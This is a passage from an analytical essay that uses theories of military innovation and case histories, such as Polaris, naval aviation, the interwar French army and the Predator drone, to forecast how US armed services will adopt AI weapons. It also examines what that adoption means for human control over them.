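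Cote (1996), in *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, tested the theory by comparing Polaris with Trident II, a later submarine missile. In both periods, national leaders worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear forces, and the Navy had a better alternative. The Navy developed Polaris to compete with the land-based forces, and the Air Force then made those forces harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, the services had settled into cooperation, so the Navy treated its new missile as a complement to the land-based forces, and those forces became no safer.

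A forecaster should therefore watch the service that stands to lose a mission as well as the one building the new weapon. But the comparison covers only two cases, and Cote found the link somewhat weaker in the second. Sapolsky supervised Cote's thesis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Cote's most practical conclusion is that civilian leaders can manipulate competition to get new doctrine. A defense secretary could apply this by giving two services the same AI task.

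Polaris is a less encouraging precedent for oversight. Raborn's office promoted a planning method called PERT, which broke the program into a network of tasks and tracked their timing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Sapolsky found that PERT helped shield the program from review by the Navy Department and Congress. Despite the formal charts, managers kept making flexible, informal decisions, which probably helped them move quickly, and Polaris worked. But a service racing to field an autonomous weapon could likewise use impressive test dashboards to satisfy outsiders who never see how managers decide that the weapon is ready.

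Rivalry between services also produces duplicate weapons systems. Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) argue that the United States has nuclear bombers, land-based missiles and submarines because the services competed for the mission, and that officials supplied the strategic rationale later. They estimate that a smaller arsenal carried only by submarines would save roughly $20 billion a year. Defenders of the three systems reply that duplication is not always wasteful, because each system insures against a failure in the others.

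Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, makes the more basic objection that services fighting over one budget are unlikely to give civilians the single best answer to a military problem, which is what civilians want. The Army, for instance, would argue for destroying a target with artillery even if a cruise missile cost less. Sapolsky could answer that civilians learn more from two biased experts who attack each other's plans than from two who have agreed beforehand. That works if civilians can judge the arguments. They can compare the cost of a shell and a missile fairly easily, but two targeting programs are harder to compare because their results depend on data that only their owners hold.

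### Change through cooperation: Battlefield Air Interdiction

Armed services can innovate in peacetime without rivalry, as the Air Force did when it adopted Battlefield Air Interdiction. The mission was to attack enemy forces that had not yet reached the front but would soon affect the fighting there. The Army wanted it for AirLand Battle, its early 1980s doctrine for stopping a Soviet offensive in Europe. Airmen had long resisted tying their aircraft to the Army's plans, yet the Air Force wrote the mission into its doctrine and spent heavily on suitable sensors and weapons. The heads of the two services also signed an agreement known as the 31 Initiatives, which ranged from combat rescue to joint target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

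The most likely explanation is that the Air Force faced a foreign and a domestic threat at once. The Soviet Union had built up a large conventional force that neither service could expect to stop alone. Reformers in Congress and the Pentagon were also criticizing the Air Force's expensive and complicated aircraft, so it needed a convincing use for them and good relations with the Army. A service that faces only a foreign enemy can insist on its own plan for defeating it, and one that faces only domestic critics can usually wait for them to lose interest. Services seldom face strong pressure from both at once, which would explain why comparable peacetime cases are so hard to find.

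Cooperation between the Army and the Air Force did not settle which service controlled which missions. In 1988, *Sorting Out the AirLand Partnership*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the joint work was itself causing disputes, including over whether the Army's longer-range rockets entitled it to more say in deep attacks. The Air Force dropped Battlefield Air Interdiction as a separate mission in the 1990s, after the Soviet threat had ended.

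The case shows that rivalry is not necessary for innovation, but it fits the broader idea that services change when their position is in danger. The case is also relevant to AI because some of the most useful systems need cooperation between services. If an Army drone finds a target for a Navy missile, the two services must share data and agree on who may approve the attack. Such links will probably grow slowly unless the services fear both a foreign enemy and cuts to their favored programs.

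### Rosen's argument and the aircraft carrier

Rosen's argument starts inside each service, with respected senior officers who notice a lasting change in the conditions of war and form what he calls a new theory of victory. According to Sloan's (1994) *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation*, such a theory must describe what the next war will look like and how officers must fight to win it. In the US Navy after the First World War, the changes were the country's commitments across the Pacific and the arrival of the airplane. Officers knew little about Japanese naval plans and, according to *Winning the Next War*, worked out what carriers might do largely through war games.

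The senior officers must then turn the theory into new tasks that people practice every day. Joseph Reeves, who commanded the fleet's aircraft squadrons in the later 1920s, drilled crews on the Navy's first carrier to launch and recover many more aircraft than before. Rosen argued that without such work, a new theory stays abstract and the organization behaves as before.

The promotion path is the part of the argument that matters most for forecasting. Rosen expected the ablest young officers to avoid new tasks if the officers who mastered them could not reach high rank. Rear Admiral William Moffett, a former battleship captain who ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921, built a promotion path for aviators. A short course allowed senior officers to qualify as aviation observers, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for aviators and observers. Pilots could then hope for a major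 command without leaving aviation. Moffett was able to build this path because other admirals accepted him as one of their own. Rosen thought that mavericks, whom Posen considered important, usually lack the power to protect anyone's career.

The service then has to wait for the young officers to rise. Rosen called this a generational change and advised planners to think 20 to 30 years ahead. That is a planning horizon, not an average of his cases, but other evidence is consistent with it. Moulton and Pusillo (2025), in *Joint Innovation*, say British air defense took two decades to develop. In the Navy, 23 years passed between the founding of Moffett's bureau and the creation of five-star rank in December 1944. The promotions that followed included no naval aviators, according to Time's *Clipped Wings*, which called airmen "the Navy's younger sons." Many of them blamed Admiral Ernest King,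 the head of the Navy. King had earned his pilot's wings in his late forties, so qualifying late did not necessarily make a senior officer an ally of the specialists.

Two failed innovations that Rosen studied support the emphasis on careers. British naval aviation and the US Army's counterinsurgency effort in the 1960s both had outside support, but neither gave ambitious officers a reliable path to promotion. Avant attributed the Army's failure to divided civilian control, while Rosen pointed out that advising a foreign army did little to help an American officer get promoted. These explanations are compatible, since President Kennedy had little influence over the Army's promotion boards.

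Two decades of peacetime work did not fully prepare the Navy for carrier warfare. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* stresses how fragile American carrier operations still were when World War II began and how much the Navy learned by fighting. The promotion path had given it ships, pilots and some suitable commanders to learn with.

Sloan summarizes research by Ronald Kurth, a retired admiral, who found that naval officers were usually more loyal to their own community, such as submariners or fighter pilots, than to the Navy as a whole. But they put the Navy first when the Air Force threatened to take one of its missions. Strong rivalry with another service may therefore lead a service's branches to accept a weapon they would otherwise block.

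### Forecasts of speed and control

The rivalry argument predicts faster adoption when at least two services could plausibly perform the same mission and the winner will get more funding. It also predicts that the services will build similar systems separately. If one service's hold on the mission is already secure, the theory gives no reason to expect fast adoption.

Its forecast for human control is mixed. A service has good reason to publicize a rival's failed test, but it also has reason to shorten its own tests, because the first to field a working system gains a stronger claim to the mission. The balance probably depends on three things:

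- **An alternative to offer.** The CSIS essay suggests that a service still building an alternative to the F-35 fighter might have advertised the F-35's flaws. A service with nothing to sell in its place gains little from criticizing a rival.
- **Access to results.** Classified or contractor-owned test data can keep a rival from finding failures at all.
- **Different weaknesses.** If two services buy software from the same AI company, exposing a fault in one system may discredit both.

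In a 1996 article quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*, Sapolsky attributed candor to "a very tight budget and a few smart rivals." The bills before Congress suggest that the 2027 budget will not be tight. When every service has enough money for its drones, each can hurry its own program without attacking the others'. The current forecast should therefore give more weight to services rushing tests than to services exposing flaws in each other's programs.

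Rushing may not produce lasting change. *The Innovation Gamble*, Magula's 2026 dissertation, compares eight peacetime innovations. Those that lasted came from organizations that tested the idea rigorously before spreading it and controlled all the parts that had to change together. In one case, the Pentomic reorganization of the 1950s, the Army was losing funding to the Air Force and redesigned its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield, then abandoned the design within a few years. Rivalry can therefore speed up adoption at first but slow it over a decade. Eight cases are too few to prove this, but they give a service that wants its changes to last a reason to keep its tests.

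Duplicate systems also make control less consistent. Two services with similar weapons may set different rules for who can launch them and how to stop them, and a commander who directs both services must learn both sets of rules. According to War on the Rocks, Cold War turf battles wasted time and money and created new dangers in command and control, and AI could revive such battles.

Rosen's argument predicts that the way a service fights will change slowly until officers who specialize in AI can reach senior rank. It does not predict that every AI product will spread slowly. Sloan observes that armed forces resist change "unless it is disguised as doing the same thing better." Software that helps a staff prepare the usual briefing faster should spread quickly because it threatens nobody's career. An autonomous aircraft that replaces a squadron of pilots should spread much more slowly, even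 if it works well.

Rosen's argument can be extended to human control, which he did not study. Officers will defend human decisions most strongly where making them leads to high rank. A fighter pilot's role in an attack should therefore last longer than that of an analyst who checks targets at a headquarters, whether or not the pilot's judgment prevents more mistakes. This protection would weaken as a new generation of AI specialists rises through the ranks. They may know much more about how the systems fail, but their promotions would depend on the systems' success, and they would have less reason to insist on a human role that didn't advance their own careers.

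The rivalry forecast would be less credible if services with no competitor adopted AI weapons as fast as those with one. Rosen's forecast would be wrong if a service rebuilt its main combat units around autonomous systems while still promoting the same kinds of officers to its highest ranks, but large purchases of such systems alone would not refute it.

### Indicators, and the record in the US services

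New career fields are the earliest sign that a service is building a promotion path. The Air Force still had no career field for AI engineers in June 2025, when *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) asked readers to imagine one. Other services have moved a little further. The Navy created an enlisted robotics specialty in 2024, and the Army announced an AI officer field in December 2025. New robotics career fields ordered in late 2026 would add to these.

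These fields are too young to have produced senior leaders. US officers usually need around 25 years of service to become generals or admirals. An Army captain who transferred to the AI field in 2026 after eight years of service would reach that rank in about 2043, and a lieutenant commissioned in 2026 would reach it in about 2051. A service could shorten the wait by training officers who are already senior, as Moffett did, although King's example suggests that specialists may not accept them as fellow specialists.

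Someone also has to protect the career path while the young officers rise. Moffett ran his bureau for 12 years, but RAND's *Managing General and Flag Officers* found that two- and three-star officers now spend about two years in each assignment on average. A general who created an AI career field would probably leave before its first members came up for an important promotion. Sweeney proposes a senior Air Force leader for AI who would serve six to ten years. Creating such a post would be better evidence of a service's lasting commitment than another strategy document.

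Promotion board results show whether officers in a career field can reach senior rank and command. Forecasters can compare the share of AI specialists whom boards select for colonel or Navy captain, and for command, with the share among all officers competing for the same rank. If a field's officers do well at the middle ranks but never become commanders, the service is treating the field as a technical specialty, which Rosen considered a dead end. Moulton and Pusillo, both serving officers, wrote in 2025 that the military had no defined path for developing innovative leaders. A forecaster interested in control should also check how officers from test organizations fare. If signing a critical test report regularly hurts an officer's career, the organization's formal independence will have little effect.

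Budget shares show whether a service is giving something up. The Air Force's spending on strategic forces fell from $37.4 billion in 1962 to $7.5 billion in 1978, while its spending on tactical forces roughly doubled between 1964 and 1985. That shift came before and during its cooperation with the Army, and was a better sign of change than any single purchase. For AI, the comparable measure is how much a service spends on autonomous systems relative to the crewed systems they could replace. If Congress provides extra money, the service can fund both and postpone the choice. Small experimental budgets are also weak evidence of change. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, invested $406 million in 109 projects from 2015 to 2020, and Moulton and Pusillo report that roughly 23 percent of its efforts reached troops in the field.

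Disputes over which service owns a mission are the most direct sign of rivalry. According to War on the Rocks, the first defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked the service chiefs in March 1948, "Who will do what with what?" Their agreement at Key West, Florida, divided the services' main functions but did not end the arguments, and the Army and Air Force later had a similar dispute over armed drones such as the Predator. AI makes missions harder to divide because the same software can serve missions that belong to different services.

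Before the 2026 reorganization, ownership of AI and autonomy was scattered. The Air Force founded an innovation office, AFWERX, in 2017, and the Army created its Futures Command the next year, both partly on the model of the Defense Innovation Unit. Such offices compete for attention and ideas, but none owns a combat mission. Counter-drone defense came closer to having a single owner. In 2019 the defense secretary put the Army in charge of coordinating defense against small drones, and in August 2025 Hegseth replaced the Army-led joint office with a task force that answers to the deputy secretary. The change gave the mission a stronger sponsor in Washington, but officers on the task force still depend on their own services for promotion.

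## Forecasting from organizational culture

Officers often defend a way of fighting because they believe in it, not only because it brings them money or promotion. The cultural school treats beliefs shared across a service as a cause of its behavior in their own right. The theory is better at forecasting which tasks a service will give to AI than how many.

Cultural explanations can easily become circular. An analyst can say that an army rejected a new weapon because its culture was conservative, or bought it because its culture was adaptable. Neither statement explains anything, because the only evidence for the culture is the decision itself. A useful account has to name a particular belief and show, from other evidence, that officers held it before they made their choice.

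### The French army and one-year conscripts

Elizabeth Kier, in *The Culture of National Security* (1996), gives a cultural account of the French army between the world wars. For most of the 1920s, French war plans called for striking into Germany at the start of a conflict. In 1928, left-wing and republican parties cut conscription to one year over the army's opposition, because the left feared that soldiers who spent years in barracks would obey reactionary officers against the republic. By 1929, the army's war plans were thoroughly defensive.

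The officers' belief that only professional soldiers could attack connects these events. They thought one-year conscripts could fight methodically from prepared positions but could not handle modern equipment or show the dash that an offensive needed. Once Parliament had given them an army of such men, they saw no alternative to defense. Kier therefore calls culture an "intervening variable." Politicians set a constraint, and the army's beliefs shape its response. An army with different beliefs might have trained its conscripts to attack.

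Other explanations fit the case less well. The army did not lack money. In 1936 the government gave it five billion francs more than the nine billion the chief of the general staff had requested. Officers knew about mechanized warfare, and civilians mostly left doctrine to them. German rearmament came too late to explain the change. Posen argued that France chose defense to avoid looking aggressive to Britain, whose help it needed, but Kier found no evidence that either government worried about this.

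Officers might have disparaged conscripts only to win back a longer term of service, so Kier checked whether they were sincere. Before the First World War, French commanders dismissed intelligence reports that Germany would put reservists in its front lines, and they underestimated the German attack by at least 680,000 men. An army gains nothing from such a mistake, so the commanders probably believed what they said about part-trained soldiers. The German army used its reserves to attack, so the belief did not simply follow from the facts of military service.

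Charles de Gaulle's campaign for tanks in the 1930s is further evidence that French officers could not imagine conscripts carrying out an offensive. He was desperate to restore the offensive, but he wanted armored divisions manned by 100,000 professionals serving six years each, although he knew how strongly the left opposed a professional army. When he sought help from the politician Paul Reynaud, fellow officers were scandalized, and the high command dropped him from the promotion list. Posen's theory relies on civilians helping mavericks, but Reynaud's help made de Gaulle less effective.

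In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, the historian Douglas Porch disputes Kier's claim that doctrine caused the French and British defeat. He blames the two countries' failure to carry out their doctrines effectively. If Porch is right, the belief may have done less harm, but Kier's explanation of why the army chose defense still largely holds, and a forecaster mainly needs that explanation.

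A safeguard imposed by Congress could work like the conscription law. If the Senate committee's rule on human judgment survives, each service will have to decide what counts as compliance. Limits set before launch may satisfy a service that regards judgment as the commander's job, while one that regards it as the operator's job may insist on a radio link to every drone and buy fewer drones that can work without a link.

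### Three countries and one set of weapons

Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) examines why the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel drew different lessons from precision-guided weapons and the sensors and computers that direct them. The Soviet Union developed a theory about these weapons before it had them. The United States built them about a decade before it recognized how much they could change war. Israel was the first to use them in battle, in Lebanon in 1982, but developed a theory about them later than the other two countries.

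Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* traces the Soviet theory to debates in the mid-1970s. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, argued that the new weapons were a break with the past and that units and plans would have to change to suit them. Soviet theorists expected accurate conventional strikes to become about as effective as tactical nuclear weapons, but the military never put the theory into practice.

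*The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, another chapter of the book, describes almost the reverse in the United States. The Pentagon developed precision weapons to destroy the second wave of a Soviet attack, and for years treated them as better tools for that job. US intelligence had translated many of the Soviet writings, but its analysts predicted only gradual improvements in individual systems. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit led by Andrew Marshall, brought the Soviet idea into American military debate around the end of the Cold War.

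Adamsky explains the difference mainly by national habits of thought. Americans tended to break a problem into parts and look for a technical fix, while Soviet officers started from theory and looked for connections. But part of the evidence is organizational. The Soviet General Staff was responsible for thinking about future war across all the services, while the American Joint Staff was weak at long-term planning and left most new ideas to the individual services. A forecaster can check which of these arrangements a country has without accepting any theory of national psychology.

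Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, pointed out that the book's three cases are not independent. Soviet theorists studied American weapons, the Americans later learned from Soviet theory, and the Israelis followed both. The book therefore describes one connected history, which is weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

The sociologist Thomas Crosbie, reviewing *The Culture of Military Innovation* in 2010, objected that Adamsky's theory amounts to cultural determinism. If American culture prevented strategists from thinking as the Soviets did, it is hard to explain how the Americans in Marshall's office managed to do so. Adamsky answers that they had consciously suppressed most of the traits of American strategic culture, and that this exception proved the rule. But a theory that counts its exceptions as support cannot be proven wrong, which is the usual complaint about cultural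 explanations. Crosbie recommended studying the culture of organizations instead of nations.

### Writing the beliefs down first

The best reply to this complaint is to specify the beliefs before looking at the outcome. Kier's method can be turned into a procedure for forecasting:

1. Choose the group that will make or carry out the decision. This will usually be a service or one of its branches.
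2. Read what its members wrote before the decision arose. Kier recommends academy curricula, training manuals, internal communications, officers' personal histories and the leading military journals, and also looking for ideas that members treat as taboo.
3. State each belief so that evidence could contradict it. "The army is traditional" is too vague, but "only an officer who has led troops in combat can judge whether a strike is worth the risk" is specific enough.
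4. Look for a past case in which acting on the belief cost the group something. This helps to separate real beliefs from bargaining positions.
5. Record what the belief predicts, along with what money, outside threats and rivalry would predict without it. If all the predictions agree, the case cannot show whether culture matters.

A forecaster still has some discretion, because a service holds many beliefs at once and the forecaster has to guess which will matter. French generals argued for years about whether fortifications should support an attack or replace one. Someone who read their papers in 1925 would have found plenty of support for the offensive. They would also have found a low opinion of conscripts, but that belief became decisive only when Parliament changed the law. Cultural forecasts are therefore more reliable when they state how a service will respond if a particular law,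 budget or technology arrives.

### The forecast: which tasks, and whose judgment

Services will probably be quickest to automate work that their officers hold in low regard and slowest to automate roles that confer status. How much they automate in total will depend more on money, threats and civilian pressure than on culture.

In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider and Macdonald (2025) take a similar approach to the American record. They ask why some uncrewed systems, including mines and missiles as well as drones, became popular while others languished. Their answer stresses beliefs. Coventry (2026), reviewing the book, identifies the beliefs that technology advances in leaps that reward whoever moves first and that the public will not tolerate casualties. The Hoover Institution adds the services' identities to the explanation. Rhodes, in another review, *Land Power Library*, notes that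 a US system needs more than technical maturity and good test results to win funding. If so, a system that fits a service's beliefs may also survive some bad test results.

This is the forecast for a few kinds of military work. The judgments about status are rough, and a forecaster would need to check them for each service.

| Work | Likely status | Forecast | Importance of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
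| Transcribing radio messages, updating maps | Low | Early automation | Usually small, though errors can spread |
| Checking that a proposed target is what the data suggest | Low to middling | Early automation | Very large |
| Approving a strike | High | A person keeps the role | Large, if that person can question the advice |
| Flying a combat aircraft | High | Slow automation | Varies with the mission |

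The second row is the most worrying. Officers may give up checking targets with little argument because the work is tedious and brings no prestige, even though it is where a person is most likely to notice that a supposed headquarters is a school. They would defend the commander's right to approve the strike. A force could then still require a commander to approve every attack after removing most of the people who might have given the commander a reason to refuse. Organizational culture is therefore likely to protect human power to authorize force better than human power to understand what a system is doing.

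Rosen's theory of promotion and the cultural approach give similar forecasts for many jobs, but they differ where a role brings respect without leading to high rank. A Marine rifleman will almost certainly never become a general, so promotion gives the Marine Corps little reason to protect the rifleman's decision to shoot, but the Corps' beliefs might give it one. Adamsky repeats a saying that the Air Force and Navy start with machines and find people to operate them, whereas the Army and Marine Corps start with people and give them equipment. On that basis, the Army and Marine Corps should prefer AI that helps a soldier over AI that replaces one. The difference may be modest, because all four services have faith in technology.

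Danger complicates the forecast because armies that want to avoid casualties will often automate a deadly role even if they admire it. Bomb disposal, for example, earns great respect, but armies still send robots to do it.

Ease of automation is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. Dull work tends to be repetitive, and repetitive work is easier to automate, so a service might automate it first whatever its officers believed. The two explanations differ on admired tasks that machines can already do well and unglamorous tasks that they do badly, so the Air Force's history with pilots and drones is a better test than office software. Evidence that services with very different beliefs but similar budgets and missions automated the same tasks in the same order would count against the cultural forecast.

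### What Australian officers said about AI

The most detailed study of how officers' beliefs affect AI in command is *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023), which draws on interviews with 17 serving Australian Army officers and one defense civil servant between August and November 2020. Theo Farrell's earlier work helped define the cultural school. The researchers chose people from different roles who were involved in some aspect of innovation. Many were lieutenant colonels, from branches including artillery, cavalry, signals and intelligence. Two major generals and a brigadier also took part.

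The Australian Army had published a strategy for robotics and autonomous systems in 2018, hoping that pairing soldiers with machines would reduce casualties, let a small force do the work of a larger one, and speed up decisions. Most of the officers accepted these aims, and one called data processing "the dull end of planning." They could imagine AI analyzing terrain, or playing the enemy when a headquarters tested its plans. This fits the forecast that armed forces will give AI tedious work first, although the officers were describing what they would accept, not what the Army had done.

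The officers were much less comfortable with advice they could not explain. Some asked how they were supposed to trust a decision aid "when we don't understand the AI algorithms." Another said commanders "are not comfortable if the decision-making process is not theirs," and would be even less comfortable if machines made the decisions. The second comment is about who makes the decision as much as whether the system is reliable. An officer with that concern might object to a system that had passed every test, but might accept a poor one that left the final choice to the commander.

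Many also worried about their own roles. They understood that the official aim was to give people and machines the work that suited each, but suspected that officers would be left with whatever the machines could not yet do.

### How failed digitization shaped the doubts

Much of this skepticism came from experience with earlier computer systems. Since the late 1990s the Australian Army had tried to replace paper maps and voice reports with digital networks. One interviewee described its current program, LAND 200, as "our third go." The program included a battle management system, which shows commanders where their units are on a digital map. The Army bought the software from an Israeli company and hoped to connect it to communications equipment from an American one. Most units' equipment could not carry enough data, so the positions of friendly troops appeared late and the map was at times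 misleading.

The problems made one another worse. Outfitting a single brigade could take up to three years, so new equipment had to work alongside older systems it wasn't designed to connect to. Officers came to see each version as temporary and not worth learning, and some ignored the system or switched it off. By the time the Army proposed adding AI to these networks, many officers had already heard similar promises about the networks themselves.

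One participant described a major exercise in 2017 at which the commander ordered the headquarters to use the battle management system. The staff could not get it to do anything useful. They used it to brief the commander and ran the battle by other means.

The staff's resistance protected human control in that people kept making the decisions with methods they understood. But it also hid the failure from the commander, who was best placed to demand a repair. If the commander took the briefing as proof that the system worked, the Army may have gained false evidence for the system. Openly refusing to use it would have been a better safeguard than quietly avoiding it.

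The story also suggests that use can be a misleading measure of adoption. Hegseth's AI strategy ties funding partly to use, so American staffs have a reason to do what the Australian headquarters did. A forecaster should ask whether a unit could have operated without the system, and whether anyone changed a decision because of it.

### Mission command

Beliefs about leadership affected the officers' views too. The Australian Army's doctrine is mission command, in which a commander sets the objective and subordinates decide how to reach it. Digital networks make this harder because they let senior officers watch small units in detail and interfere with them. One officer said that in practice "mission command and micromanagement tend to go hand-in-hand." Headquarters had also grown to handle all the information, and a general recalled a brigade headquarters so large that it could not move.

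Some officers did not blame the technology. They argued that mission command had always allowed close supervision, and that commanders delegate to subordinates they trust. On this view, AI could help, because a junior leader with better tools would earn more freedom. Official plans are similar. The Australian military's concept for future command would keep mission command and use software to help lower-level units coordinate among themselves.

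Supporters of both centralization and delegation can present AI as serving mission command, so a commitment to the doctrine does not by itself predict where decisions will be made. Who can see a unit's data and who can override its choices are more useful indicators. Delegation can also improve control over individual attacks while weakening control over errors across the force. A captain close to the fighting may understand an attack better than a distant general, but a hundred captains using the same flawed software could repeat an error before the general noticed it.

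### The case for gradual innovation

Neads and colleagues use the interviews to argue that an army can also innovate gradually, through professional debate. This challenges the common view that armed forces stay the same for long periods and then change in painful bursts. Each program makes some next steps easier and others harder. As officers argue about what worked, they reach enough agreement to continue in a particular direction. Contact with allies reinforces this, and the British, American and Australian plans for AI in command resemble one another closely.

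The Army's early projects fit this description. They are modest steps that address complaints officers had made. Microsoft agreed to build a tool that transcribes spoken radio messages, which would extend the existing network to troops who still rely on voice. The Army also merged separate purchasing programs to reduce problems with incompatible equipment.

The argument for consensus is weaker than the argument for continuity. Enthusiasts and skeptics agreed that faster decisions were desirable but disagreed about whether AI could deliver them. Agreeing on a goal is also much easier than agreeing to give up a role. Gradual change does not show that the people carrying it out were persuaded. LAND 200 built on earlier programs, yet one officer said that "a couple of senior leaders have forced this on the organisation."

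Gradual change can help humans keep control, because it gives officers time to learn where a system fails and small steps are easier to reverse. But small steps also attract less scrutiny. A headquarters might adopt software to transcribe messages, then to summarize them, then to suggest orders based on the summaries. Each addition looks like a minor improvement, and no one ever has to ask whether the commander still understands the battle. In the United States, this kind of software would generally not trigger the senior review of autonomous weapons either. To avoid this problem, a service that changes gradually could set a date for reviewing the whole system, however small the latest update was.

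### What 18 interviews can show

Eighteen interviews can show which arguments officers make and how they connect their experiences. For example, participants from different branches described similar frustrations with failed digitization and linked them to distrust of AI. A survey with fixed answers could easily have missed that link.

The study cannot show how common any of these views are, because the participants were not a random sample. People involved in innovation may be more hopeful about technology than their colleagues, or more tired of it. The Australian Army's research center helped fund the work, which may have made some officers more careful about what they said. The account of the 2017 exercise comes from one person. It shows that staff can fake the use of a system, but not how often they do.

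In the interviews, officers also described what they expected to do with AI, but people may act differently when they are under pressure and a machine gives them an answer. Experiments on trust in AI advice are better evidence of how people act then. In 2020, the officers had not worked with today's language models, which can give a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. Such a reason might satisfy an officer who wants an explanation without making the advice any easier to check.

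The underlying concerns have lasted, however. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which presents findings from a NATO workshop, still lists trust, training and cultural adaptation among the essential conditions for people and machines to work together. A forecaster could repeat the Australian interviews in another army at little cost, ideally before it fields a new system, and ask officers which earlier systems they stopped using and whether they told their commanders.

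## Checking the three forecasts against the record of military drones

The US armed forces have bought and argued over drones since the early 1990s, long enough to compare each theory's forecast with what the services did. Drones are the closest completed test for autonomous weapons because they too threatened an admired profession and were useful to more than one service. The main weakness of the comparison is that people flew most of these drones by remote control and chose what they attacked, so the record is better evidence about how quickly the services adopt such weapons than about human control.

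### How the Air Force acquired Predator

Predator, a slow propeller-driven surveillance drone that later carried missiles, began outside the Air Force. In early 1993 President Clinton complained that nobody could find the Serb artillery shelling Sarajevo. The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of official documents, describes two responses. The CIA's director, James Woolsey, bought two Gnat 750 drones from General Atomics. On 12 July 1993 John Deutch, a civilian under secretary of defense, started a military program for a more capable aircraft, which had to fly 500 miles, watch an area for at least 24 hours and send back pictures by satellite. General Atomics adapted the Gnat and flew the first Predator on 3 July 1994.

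Strickland argues in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone* that the tight budgets of those years gave innovators an opportunity. He was Woolsey's staff officer for the project, so he saw it from the CIA's side. The services' own record had also given civilians a reason to bypass them. In 1988 Congress canceled Aquila, an artillery-spotting drone on which the Army had spent 14 years and $1.2 billion.

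The contest over who would own Predator began once the trials ended. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle 2011) describes how General Ronald Fogleman, a fighter pilot who became head of the Air Force in October 1994, came to want the drone. The Air Force was retiring its last reconnaissance jets, and Fogleman thought the Army was the wrong service to manage drones. He set up a Predator squadron in July 1995, before the Pentagon had decided who would get the aircraft. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry gave the Air Force the job of operating Predator but left development and purchasing with the Navy. Fogleman then won control of those too through Congress, with help from Representative Jerry Lewis of California. Avant's theory would predict this, since the Air Force disliked the Defense Secretary's decision and turned to Congress to change it.

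The Army flew Predator over Bosnia from a base in Hungary until the Air Force took over on 2 September 1996. Within a month, one of the Air Force's three pilots there had crashed one of the three aircraft. Army commanders complained for months that Predator flew too rarely to help them. The Air Force blamed the weather, while others blamed its pilots. A colonel whom Fogleman sent to investigate reported that the Army might be trying to get the drone back. As Sapolsky would expect, the Army had a rival claim to the mission and publicized failures that the Air Force had little reason to advertise, but it wanted more flights rather than stricter tests.

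### Arming the drone

In April 1998 the Pentagon moved the program to Big Safari, an Air Force rapid-acquisition office. Big Safari could skip most of the usual steps, including formal developmental and operational testing, and its staff aimed for an "80 percent solution." During the Kosovo war the following year, Predator crews could see Serbian vehicles but struggled to describe their positions to the pilots assigned to attack them. General John Jumper, who had commanded US air forces in Europe during that war, announced on 1 May 2000 that the drone would carry Hellfire, an Army antitank missile. On 21 June he ordered Big Safari to do the work. That month Colonel Thomas Ehrhard, one of the Air Force's experts on drones, published a dissertation in which he questioned Predator's long-term viability.

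The Predator made its first strike on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. The crew sat in a ground station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia and fired on the orders of General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably bodyguards of the Taliban leader. The satellite link kept the pilot out of danger while people still decided whether to fire, and it allowed a four-star general to order a single shot.

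Less than 16 months had passed since Jumper's order. A briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, gives the time for adding Hellfire as 61 days, but that figure must cover only part of the work. A forecaster should check when each measurement of time starts before comparing the speed of a rapid-acquisition office with that of a normal program.

The project did face an outside legal check in September 2000, when a State Department lawyer concluded that an armed Predator would be a ground-launched cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union banned. Jumper argued that the Air Force should not allow this opinion "to stand or to ripen." Richard Clarke of the National Security Council staff then pointed out that a cruise missile has a warhead, while Predator was an aircraft built to return to base. In December the Pentagon certified that the tests complied with the treaty.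 The Air Force, which had shown little interest in Predator in 1994, now treated the legal objection mainly as an obstacle.

On 11 July 2001 the Air Force told ten key members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million to "complete the Hellfire demonstration." According to the National Security Archive, the real purpose was to have armed Predators ready for a possible mission to kill Osama bin Laden. The notices that Congress now requires about autonomous weapons could also leave out the real purpose, even if every figure in them is correct.

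Whittle, whose paper the Air Force Association published, calls the armed Predator an Air Force success story and gives Jumper most of the credit. But *Innovation in the United States Air Force* (Grissom, Lee and Mueller, 2016) lists the targeting of important individuals from the air between 1990 and 2001 among the service's apparent failures to innovate, because its leaders never defined the task as an important problem. These judgments are compatible because, in Horowitz and Pindyck's terms, Big Safari took the armed drone through incubation, but implementation came later. Sam Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, also dates Predator's assimilation into military and intelligence work to the years after the September 2001 attacks.

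### What Gates could and could not get

Robert Gates became defense secretary in December 2006, when commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more aerial surveillance than they had. The Air Force counts this surveillance in combat air patrols, each of which provides coverage around the clock. According to the NDIA briefing, Predator patrols grew from 5 in 2004 to 11 in 2006 and 18 in 2007, with 31 planned for 2008. The number had therefore more than doubled in the two years before Gates could have affected it, and under him the Air Force planned to nearly triple it in the next two.

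Gates had to push the services for more drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Tries to Meet Demand for Predators* reported concern that the demands would do the Air Force lasting damage. The service's chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, offered an "all in" plan with 36 patrols. *Gates Addresses ISR UAV Difficulties* (2008) reported that Gates told officers at the Air War College on 21 April 2008 that getting the services to provide more drones had been "like pulling teeth." He acknowledged that they had doubled the capability in recent months but said it was still not good enough, according to the military news service DVIDS. Three days later he said he had meant the bureaucracy of all the services, FlightGlobal reported.

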